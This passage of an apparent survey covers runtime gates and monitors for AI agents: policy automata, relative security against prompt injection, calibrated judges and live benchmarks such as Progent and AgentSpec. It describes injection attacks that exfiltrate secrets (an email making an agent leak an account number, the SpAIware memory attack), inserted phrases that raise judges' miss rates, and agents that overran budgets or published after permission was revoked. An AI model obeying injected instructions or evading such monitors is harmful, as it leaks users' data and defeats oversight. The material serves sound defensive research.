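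Without staging, a developer can enforce a related safety rule, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This allows at most one unconfirmed payment at a time, but it does not guarantee that any payment will be confirmed.

### When the gate's record is wrong

The assumption that the predicates are correct does not hold for rules about meaning. When a rule is about plain data, the assumption most likely to fail is that the gate has an accurate record of what has happened.

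Suppose the daily cap is 100 and a transfer of 60 to Ann times out, so the gate doesn't know whether the bank made it. If the gate leaves the transfer out of its history and the agent tries again, Ann may receive 120. If the gate counts the transfer, it may block a retry that would have complied. No gate can be both sound and transparent here until it learns the outcome.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) found across 10,152 agent runs that agents often repeated essentially the same call when the outcome was uncertain. Each repeat can carry a new identifier, so a check for reused identifiers doesn't catch it. The paper's solution is a lasting record tied to the authorised action instead of the identifier. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that accepts each user confirmation for only one attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new confirmation. The gate also takes its facts only from the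 results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so an injection that gets the agent to write that the user has approved a transfer doesn't change those facts.

Facts can also change between the decision and the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. The paper proposes that the service making the change should check authority and make the change in one indivisible operation. In one test, coding agents tried to publish software to production after the owner had revoked permission. A service that checked only whether the software had changed published it in all 12 cases,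 while a service with the proposed check published it in none.

Santos-Grueiro also shows how a gate can make a wrong decision even when each of its checks returns a correct answer. Suppose the owner of a support ticket gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. If the gate checks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval names the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, yet no live approval covers version 8. The gate has to check both conditions on the same approval.

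### Checking a rule set in advance

By Theorem 1, a gate can run any policy automaton it receives. A developer would also want to know beforehand whether the rules make sense, and the most basic check is whether they can ever forbid anything. For example, a typo might produce a rule that blocks a transfer only when the recipient's total is both above 100 and below 10, which is impossible.

Ray proves in Theorem 6 that no program can perform this check for every policy that uses two counters which can go up, go down and be compared with zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are computers with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter (or jump to another instruction if the counter is already zero), or halt the machine. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt.

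Ray turns any Minsky machine into a policy as follows:

1. The automaton has one state for each instruction of the machine.
2. An action called "tick" makes the automaton carry out the current instruction.
3. An action called "safe" moves it to a state in which it permits everything from then on.
4. The state for the halt instruction is the forbidden one.

The policy forbids something exactly when the machine halts. A program that could check every policy could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

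A gate can still easily enforce such a policy, because it only has to carry out one instruction per action. A checker can also succeed on many particular policies. In *Tether*, a language model tries either to prove that a policy satisfies a stated property on traces of every length, or to find a trace that violates it. The Lean proof checker verifies the proof, so an error by the model cannot produce a false guarantee. The model may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

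Theorem 7 shows that an automatic check always succeeds for policies whose counters can only go up and whose tests each compare one counter, plus the proposed amount if necessary, with a fixed number. The check is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although it may take exponentially long. These policies include caps per recipient, rate limits, overall quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

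Comparing two counters must also be forbidden. Otherwise, two counters that only increase could simulate one that can also decrease. The first would count additions and the second subtractions, and the simulated counter would be zero whenever the two were equal.

### A daily cap, worked through

To enforce a cap of 100 per recipient per day, for example, the automaton keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day. It blocks a transfer if the amount would push that counter above 100.

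| Day | Proposed transfer | Test | Decision | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 to Ann | 0 + 60 = 60 | allow | Ann, Monday: 60 |
| Monday | 90 to Bob | 0 + 90 = 90 | allow | Bob, Monday: 90 |
| Monday | 50 to Ann | 60 + 50 = 110 | block | Ann, Monday: 60 |
| Monday | 40 to Ann | 60 + 40 = 100 | allow | Ann, Monday: 100 |
| Tuesday | 50 to Ann | 0 + 50 = 50 | allow | Ann, Tuesday: 50 |

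No counter has to go down on Tuesday, because the new day brings a new pair with its own counter.

Counter values and the number of recipients are both unlimited in principle, so the advance check needs two simplifications. First, the checker can record every total above 100 as 101, because no test distinguishes between them. This leaves 102 possible values, from 0 to 101. It treats large amounts the same way, so a transfer of 5,000 counts as 101. Second, the checker has to follow only one recipient, because one recipient's transfers never affect another's counter. If a trace with a thousand recipients breaks the cap, the transfers to one of them break it on their own.

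In this example, the checker quickly finds that a single transfer of 101 breaks the rule, so the rule does forbid something. The check would not reveal that someone had typed 10,000 instead of 1,000, because the mistyped rule also forbids something.

Small changes to the policy can take it outside the class. If a refund should restore Ann's allowance, her counter must be able to go down. A cap on any 24-hour period also requires this, because old transfers would have to drop out of the total. A cap per calendar day lets the agent send Ann 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after.

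The cap also relies on a trusted clock to supply the date, and on each recipient having only one name. If Ann has two accounts and the gate treats them as two recipients, she can receive 200. But the assumption most likely to fail is that the gate finishes with one transfer before it checks the next. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, includes an experiment in which three child agents shared a budget of 60 units and each was about to spend 23. All three passed the check before any of them had spent anything, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs, but in none of 30 when the program locked the budget during each check and reserved the amount in advance.

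### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

Ray's theorems are about rules that a single run can break, so they do not cover noninterference. Noninterference is also too strict a definition of secrecy for many assistants. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell outsiders when its user is free.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, an imaginary version whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if any injection reveals only what the reference agent would also reveal in response to some message from an outsider.

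The framework covers agents that plan first and then execute. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any outside text. The reference agent carries out this plan exactly. The real agent has the same plan, but at any step its model may follow an instruction in text it has read and make an extra call. The arguments of that call can include anything in the agent's memory. The attacker chooses what the text says, which texts the model treats as instructions, and when the model follows them. Both agents run under the same monitor, which allows or denies each call and each read of untrusted text.

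Two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the first run contains σ₁, the second contains σ₂, the attacker supplied the same text in both, and the attacker observed different things. Write O for the real agent with its monitor and V for the reference agent with the same monitor. O is relatively secure if, for every σ₁ and σ₂,

O leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ V leaks (σ₁, σ₂),

where the runs of V start with the same memory and trusted inputs as those of O.

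The attacker's text may differ between O and V. An assistant that discloses the calendar because of the text "send me your calendar" still counts as secure, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same result. It is not secure if the text "also include the reset code" makes it disclose a password reset code, because no message makes the reference agent do that.

This freedom can let an injection leak more than the plan does and still count as secure. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a PIN and replies whether the guess is right. The reference agent's replies then distinguish any two PINs when the guess is one of them. An injection that sends the whole PIN therefore counts as secure, even though a single guess reveals far less. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rejects this case.

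#### The Leaky Summariser

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to read her account number, read the email and write the summary. The email tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number in the page's address. A run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the account number, say 1111.
2. It reads the email, whose text enters the model's context.
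3. Before the agent writes the summary, the model follows the instruction and requests the page. The monitor allows the request because the agent may use the fetch tool.

If Alice's account number were 2222, the same email would produce a different request, so the attacker can tell the two numbers apart. The reference agent never fetches anything and so reveals nothing, which means the agent that makes the request is not relatively secure.

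The Fenced Summariser differs only in its monitor, which revokes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, so the injected request fails. Dongol proves more generally that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. The monitor denies every injected call without any visible effect, so the attacker observes the same calls in both runs.

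The drawback is that an agent whose task is to reply to the email can no longer do so. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too, so a monitor that denies everything is relatively secure.

#### Verdicts on particular defences

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks every verdict. The examples include two defences, spotlighting and CaMeL. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and asks the model not to follow instructions in it. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before each call.

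| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disable sending before the agent reads the email | Secure | No injected message can get out |
| Disable sending after the agent reads the email | Leaks | The injected call comes first |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before reading the email | Secure against injected messages | The plan has used up the allowance |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends after reading the email | Leaks | The injection uses the allowance for a secret |
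| User approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks | The injected message uses the approval |
| User approves the exact message | Secure, except through timing | The injection can only send the approved text |
| Spotlighting | Leaks, unless the model respects the marks | A worst-case model ignores them |
| Labels on private values | Secure if refusals are invisible | The monitor refuses any message based on private notes, including honest ones |
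| The same labels, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on a model's answer | Leaks | Both numbers are public, but the choice depends on the secret |

The timing leak occurs when the injected message is identical to the approved one. The reply then goes out one step early, so an attacker who can measure the delay learns that the secret equals the approved text.

Any defence that depends on the model's cooperation fails in this framework, because the model is assumed to behave as badly as possible. Spotlighting is such a defence, but it may still help in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models respect its marks.

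Developers can check ordinary safety rules one at a time, but they can't check relative security this way. The Leaky Summariser is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure, if the reference agent needed that tool to disclose the same information as the agent.

The assumption of a fixed plan is the least likely to hold in practice. In the usual agent loop, the model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, so a reference agent has no plan to follow. Dongol explicitly excludes such agents.

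Even with a fixed plan, untrusted text may survive from one session to the next. In the 2024 SpAIware attack, a document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages, which sent those messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of the attack, the monitor restores the image tool at the start of each session and does not count memory as untrusted text. If it instead treats memory as untrusted, and revokes the tools for loading images and writing to memory whenever the agent reads from memory, the security theorem applies again.

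### Rules for agents that see different parts of a run

Ray and Dongol each consider a single agent with a single monitor. When several agents work together and exchange messages, there may be no component with the full history when a decision is made. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) studies what a check can do in this situation.

The main example is a code review. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed change, a Security agent scans it for vulnerabilities, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure, the security scan has cleared the change with no later critical problem, and both results are for the version being merged.

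Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass, continues testing and then finds a failure. The first report has reached the Committer, but the second is still on its way. A monitor with a complete log in time order would block the merge, because the log would show the failure before it. The Committer can't take the failure into account, because its decision can depend only on events that are causally visible to it, meaning its own events and those from which a chain of messages has reached it.

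Causal Past Logic is a language for rules that respect this limit. The condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

"@TestRunner" means "at the latest TestRunner event visible from here", and S means "since". The formula is true if the status was "passed" at some point and has not been "failed" or "pending" since. The status becomes "pending" when the TestRunner starts on a new version, so an old pass cannot count for a new version. A second condition requires the TestRunner's latest visible result to be for the version the Committer wants to merge.

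To evaluate such rules, each agent records how many of every other agent's events are visible to it, and the truth values of the relevant formulas at the latest of those events. It attaches this record to every message. The receiver compares the counts and copies the entries for any agent for which the sender's count is higher, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information.

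In the example, the TestRunner's first three events might be "pending", "passed" and "failed". The Committer's count for the TestRunner is two, so the rule is true and the Committer merges. When the next message arrives, the count rises to three and the rule becomes false, but the Committer has already merged.

Bollig proves that the value each agent computes always matches the rule's definition, and has checked the proof in Lean. The method builds on an earlier logic called PT-DTL. Its overhead is low in small workflows. Checking the code-review rule with four agents took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added about 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a different rule, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 with 32.

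The theorem guarantees that the Committer applies the rule correctly to what it can see, which may not be enough. If merging after an unseen failure is unacceptable, the TestRunner has to stop testing and confirm its result before the merge, so that no failure report can still be in transit. Child agents that share a budget likewise need a common lock, because none of them can see what the others are about to spend.

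The assumption most likely to fail in a real deployment is that agents influence each other only through messages that carry the monitor's data. Coding agents often share files or a repository. If the TestRunner writes "failed" to a shared file and the Committer's model reads it, the result enters the model's context but the Committer's count does not change, so the rule still permits the merge.

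## Statistical guarantees for rules that need a judgement

For the rule "never email personal data to an unapproved address", a gate can check the address exactly by looking it up. To detect personal data, it needs a judge, meaning a classifier or language model that returns a risk score. Fixing a threshold on that score doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge gives a low score to a table of patients identified only by room number, the gate will let that table through every time.

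The exact half still helps, because the judge's errors matter only for emails to unapproved addresses. But the gate cannot achieve soundness and transparency for the other half, so Ray works instead with its rates of misses and false blocks.

### The best achievable trade-off

Suppose a judge gives every email one of three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
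|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only emails with high scores misses 20% of violations and stops 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% of violations and stops 20% of compliant emails. If it blocks each medium-scoring email with 50% probability, both rates are 12.5%. No rule based on these scores can reach 5% on both, because blocking more medium-scoring emails lowers the first rate by as much as it raises the second.

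Ray's Theorem 2 generalizes this. For every tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that any gate using the same information can achieve. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from classical statistics. The best rule blocks the scores with the highest likelihood ratios first. A score's likelihood ratio is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among compliant actions. In the example, the ratios are 16, 1 and 1/16. The best achievable pairs of miss rate and false-block rate form the ROC curve. Extra code around the judge's score can choose a point on this curve but cannot improve the curve.

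More information can help a judge tell authorised calls from unauthorised ones. A second judge that reads the same email may notice something the first one missed, but no combination of judges can beat the best possible test of that email's text. Ray measured how much context helps, using two versions of each of 123 tool calls from AgentDojo's task plans. In one version, the instruction behind the call came from the user. In the other, the same instruction came from a tool's output, which made the call unauthorised. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell the versions apart. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored both versions equally in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter model scored both versions equally in every pair.

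The theorem covers a single decision based on information that does not depend on the gate. In operation, a block can change what the agent tries next, as it did in Ray's live reruns. Ray proves that the ROC curve and recordings of an ungated agent are then not enough to determine how much a gate will have to block. Two agents can have the same curve and behave identically without a gate, but if one stops safely after a block and the other proposes something that may be a new violation, eliminating all risk requires more blocking with the second agent.

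### Choosing a threshold from examples

Conformal calibration is a way of setting the threshold so that the miss rate has a guaranteed bound. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* actions that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a tolerated miss rate τ for a single action.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by τ and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. If *k* is zero, block everything.

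The guarantee requires new violations to be exchangeable with the examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source and in no informative order. A new violation's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score falls below the *k*-th lowest example score, which happens with probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is no more than τ. The guarantee holds however poor the judge is, but with a useless judge the gate will stop nearly every compliant action.

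Theorem 4 extends this to an episode of *H* steps. To keep the expected share of unsafe episodes at or below δ, the developer sets τ = δ/*H*. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the per-step chances, which is at most δ, even if the errors are correlated.

For ten steps and a 5% target, each step may have a miss rate of at most 0.5%. Then *k* is at least 1 only if *n* + 1 is at least 200, so the developer needs at least 199 examples of violations. With fewer, the procedure blocks everything. With 199, the threshold is the lowest score among the examples. One email with a well-hidden phone number could then lower the threshold so far that the gate blocks most ordinary mail. The procedure needs 399 examples to ignore one such email and use the second-lowest score.

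Splitting a 5% target evenly across ten steps allows a 0.5% risk at each. If every step is a violation and the errors are independent, the total risk is 4.9%, so the split is only slightly stricter than necessary. It is much stricter than necessary if violations are rare. Ray offers an alternative that calibrates on whole episodes, using the lowest score of any violation in each. By the same arithmetic, 19 recorded episodes are enough for a threshold that doesn't automatically block everything, but future episodes as a whole must resemble the recorded ones.

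The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 0.5%, and the developer would not know. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate is below the chosen level with high probability over the calibration data. Its method searches for a system prompt for the judge that has a certified miss rate and lets through as much harmless traffic as possible.

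An average over different kinds of error can hide a serious one. If account numbers make up one in twenty tampered fields and the gate misses half of those but nothing else, its overall miss rate is only 2.5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore groups the fields of tool calls by role and calibrates each group separately. Each group then has its own bound but also needs its own calibration examples.

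### Calibrating 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instruction strings from AgentDojo, made up of 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The usual measure of a judge's discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random violation higher than a random compliant item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better.

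With a target of 5% for a single action, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges because the sample was too small. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations, and each calibration used half the data, which contained only 17 or 18.

At a 10% target, most judges had a usable threshold, but it could block most compliant items. Gemma-2-9B, with an AUC of .813, missed about 1% of violations and stopped 78% of compliant items. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the statistical upper bound on that rate was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target. Ray tried four targets for each judge, for 92 combinations in total. In 24 the gate blocked everything, in 26 the upper bound on the miss rate was within the target, and in the other 42 the measured rate met the target but the upper bound did not.

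These strings are a hard test because they lack the context an agent would see them in. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own, and judges from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with the labels. On 60 tool calls written for the study, a 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of .98. With a 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and stopped 3% of compliant calls, while a 3-billion-parameter judge stopped 58% of compliant calls. The share of compliant calls stopped under the same guarantee therefore depends heavily on the judge and on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations among the 60 calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks.

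### When an attacker can change what the judge reads

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker has every reason to make them different. In Ray's model, the attacker can alter the text that the judge reads, within some limit such as a number of inserted tokens, but the proposed action stays the same. The robustness margin η is the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. Theorem 5 says that the expected share of unsafe episodes is then at most

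δ + *H*η,

or 100% if the sum is larger. In the ten-step episode, a margin of two percentage points raises the bound from 5% to 25%. A margin of ten points raises it above 100%, at which point it guarantees nothing.

To see how large such effects can be, Ray added one fixed phrase of 16 tokens to each of the 35 attack strings and kept the threshold at 0.5. Of the 11 judges with complete results, 8 missed significantly more attacks, and their miss rates rose by .20 to .60. Gemma-2-9B's rose from .229 to .800. For the other three judges, the effect was too uncertain to tell whether the miss rate rose or fell. Two of those, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed slightly fewer attacks, but newer models have since replaced both. Testing one phrase also gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could find.

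Unlike the address check, the 5% guarantee needs a margin for η. A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/*H* − η, but only if η is below δ/*H*. For ten steps, δ/*H* is half a percentage point, and the smallest of the eight increases was 40 times as large. The developer also needs a proven upper limit on η, but testing attacks only establishes a lower limit.

### A proof about guardrails in general

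In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof can't apply to every kind of gate, because a gate that refuses all transfers never allows a bad one, whatever the prompt.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) establishes something narrower, by adapting Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument applies the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits" to the prompts that a policy blocks. There are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, so the statement is true of infinitely many of these prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that one, then output the prompt.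 For large *n*, this program is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement.

The unprovable fact is therefore about the length of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter will stop it. The prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy already blocks. Vassilev's further conclusion, that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy, does not follow from this. His practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the filters and limit the damage when an attack gets through, and Ray's experiment with the inserted phrase is a better reason to follow that advice than the proof is.

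*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on gates that approve a program by reading its code. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. A gate on the forbidden operation itself, like the monitor that guards a disk's boot sector, avoids the problem. The result concerns the worst case, and simulations on 2.2 million random programs indicated that such cases are adversarial rather than typical.

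### Adding up several uncertain facts

A decision often depends on more than one judgement. Suppose the assistant wants to send two files to an outsider, and the judge puts the chance of personal data at 0.4 for each. If the gate applies a threshold of 0.5 to each file separately, it treats both as clean and sends them. But if the two facts are independent, the chance that at least one file contains personal data is

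1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64.

A gate that applied the same threshold to the combined risk would block the email. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that carries the probabilities through to the end and applies one threshold there.

They also avoid assuming independence. If the two files are copies of each other, the combined risk is 0.4, and if they can never both be sensitive, it is 0.8. When the relationship between the files is unknown, the monitor has to use 0.8 to be safe. Independence is a particularly bad assumption for repeated checks. If a redaction tool has a 10% chance of missing something, running it twice on the same file is unlikely to reduce the risk to 1%, because a tool that missed a name once will probably miss it again.

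The monitor's policy is written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Each command the agent runs adds a step to a graph of how sensitivity spreads. In the paper's example, the agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, copies it and sends the copy to an outside vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1.

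| Question | If the facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Is A still sensitive after redaction? | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10, if redaction fails only when A is sensitive |
| Is the combined file sensitive? | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, if the two risks never coincide |

A gate that blocks at 0.30 or above would stop the file in the worst-case calculation and send it under independence.

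Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. The monitor instead uses a table of probabilities for each fact and each pair of facts, and looks for the highest risk consistent with the rules. This search includes the table for every real probability distribution that follows the rules, so the computed maximum is never too low. It can be too high because the search also includes some tables that match no real distribution.

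Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, 197 from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 from ATBench, and left out those too complex for an exact calculation. On both benchmarks, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98.3% of its blocks were correct. On Intercode with a limit of 0.5, thresholding each fact separately and sampling under the assumption of independence each caught only 70.2% of the actions that should have been blocked. The monitor took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run.

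This is good evidence that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but not evidence about real leaks, because the experimenters generated the input probabilities at random and used the exact worst case as the correct answer. In practice, a developer would have to measure these probabilities. A redaction tool that makes no mistakes in 100 trials, for instance, still has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on its failure rate. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence these error rates, an assumption that failed for eight of Ray's judges.

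Long runs are also difficult because the risk adds up. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100% in the worst case and 64% if the files are independent. Knowing how the facts are related can lower the bound, but otherwise the gate ends up blocking everything.

### Predicting a violation

Some rules can be broken at a moment when there is no action for the gate to block. If a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the violation happens when the time runs out. A shield would use an accurate model of the surroundings to calculate the last safe moment. Where no such model exists, a predictive monitor learns one from past runs. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that uses the history so far to compute the probability that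 a given pattern will occur within the next *k* steps.

AgentGuard, Koohestani's monitor for a bug-fixing agent, updates its model while the agent works. It might record, for example, that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. It can then estimate how many more cycles the agent will need. A very high estimate suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper shows that such a monitor can be built but doesn't test whether it prevents harm.

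Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system earlier called Pro2Guard, do measure the effect on safety. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination follows another in recorded runs, and from these frequencies computes the chance that the agent will stay safe. If the chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. They tried both on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

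| Response | Intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from finishing most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness, but a warning doesn't enforce the rule because the model can ignore it.

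In the other test, on a driving simulator whose driver was not a language model, ProbGuard's main weakness was false alarms. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no alarms on safe drives. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

Such a monitor can be completely deterministic in operation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes one that looks up the probability of a coming violation in a table in less than a microsecond, although it needs a language model to classify about 15% of the steps. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the runs used to estimate them, and Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks.

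Even that many runs would not correct a model that leaves out something important. ProbGuard assumes that what happens next depends only on the facts it tracks. If the agent tends to forget the stove after answering the door, and none of those facts records a visitor, the estimate will understate the risk when it is highest.

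## Live benchmark runs with rules on tool calls

A gate that enforces its policy perfectly can still stop an agent from doing its job. Experimenters therefore run the agent with the gate in place and measure how often the agent causes harm and how often it finishes its task. Most of the rules in these experiments depend only on which tool the agent calls, the arguments it passes and stored records, so a program can check them exactly.

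### Two ways to write a rule

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, treat a policy as a list of permissions. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and specifies a fallback for blocked calls. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has read the list and looked up the account name, the policy contains four rules:

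```
allow search_emails    when sender = alice@gmail.com
                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails      when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg   when to = alice
```

One of the 20 emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and the agent proposes a send_email call. The gate checks the rules for that tool, starting with any "forbid" rules and then the "allow" rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. There are no rules for send_email, so the gate blocks the call by default. It returns an error message with the reason and the user's request, and the agent goes on to post the summary. Other fallbacks end the run or ask the user to decide.

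A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the proposed policy permits nothing that the current one blocks, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, so a prompt injection that manipulates the policy-writing model cannot add permissions unnoticed.

The rules of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, instead describe situations that call for intervention. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and a response:

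```
rule inspect_transfer
trigger   the agent is about to make a transfer
check     the recipient is not a family member
enforce   ask the user
```

If the agent proposes to send 100 dollars to Bob, the gate pauses the payment and looks Bob up. The payment goes ahead if Bob is the user's son, but needs confirmation if Bob is a new colleague. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to revise its plan. Revision is not deterministic enforcement, because the model's output again determines what happens next.

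The two styles differ most on calls that nobody anticipated. Suppose a developer adds a second payment tool, pay_bill, without writing a rule for it. Progent blocks the tool until a rule allows it, so a forgotten rule tends to make the agent fail its task. The AgentSpec rule never triggers and the payment goes through, so a forgotten rule tends to result in a violation.

### Attacks, hazards and unfinished tasks

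Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task success stayed about the same. They compared Progent with six other defences, including three classifiers that look for injections. The most informative comparison is with a filter that removes every tool the task does not seem to need. The filter ignores arguments, so it either removes a tool the task requires or lets the attacker call that tool with any arguments. More attacks and fewer tasks succeeded with the filter than with Progent.

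On a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced attack success to zero.

These headline results do not depend on the solver's check, because the experimenters automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The low attack success rates come from exact enforcement of permissions that the language model chose well. The first policy alone, which the model wrote before the agent had read any outside text, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed a review. Injections aimed at the policy-writing model, such as a request to permit all tools, raised attack success only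 slightly, even with automatic approval.

The figures also leave out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. A permission to book hotels covers the attacker's choice as well as the user's, and Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's scope. GPT-4o is also an old model. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 carried out only 6.8% of the attacks without Progent, so the rules had less to prevent. With Progent, it carried out 0.5%.

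AgentSpec's tests used dangerous instructions from the user instead of injections, and compared each agent only with the same agent without rules. The first agent wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of the risky code, but in their results by category, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities. Flagged programs went to the user for a decision. The researchers played the user themselves and let 58 programs through as harmless.

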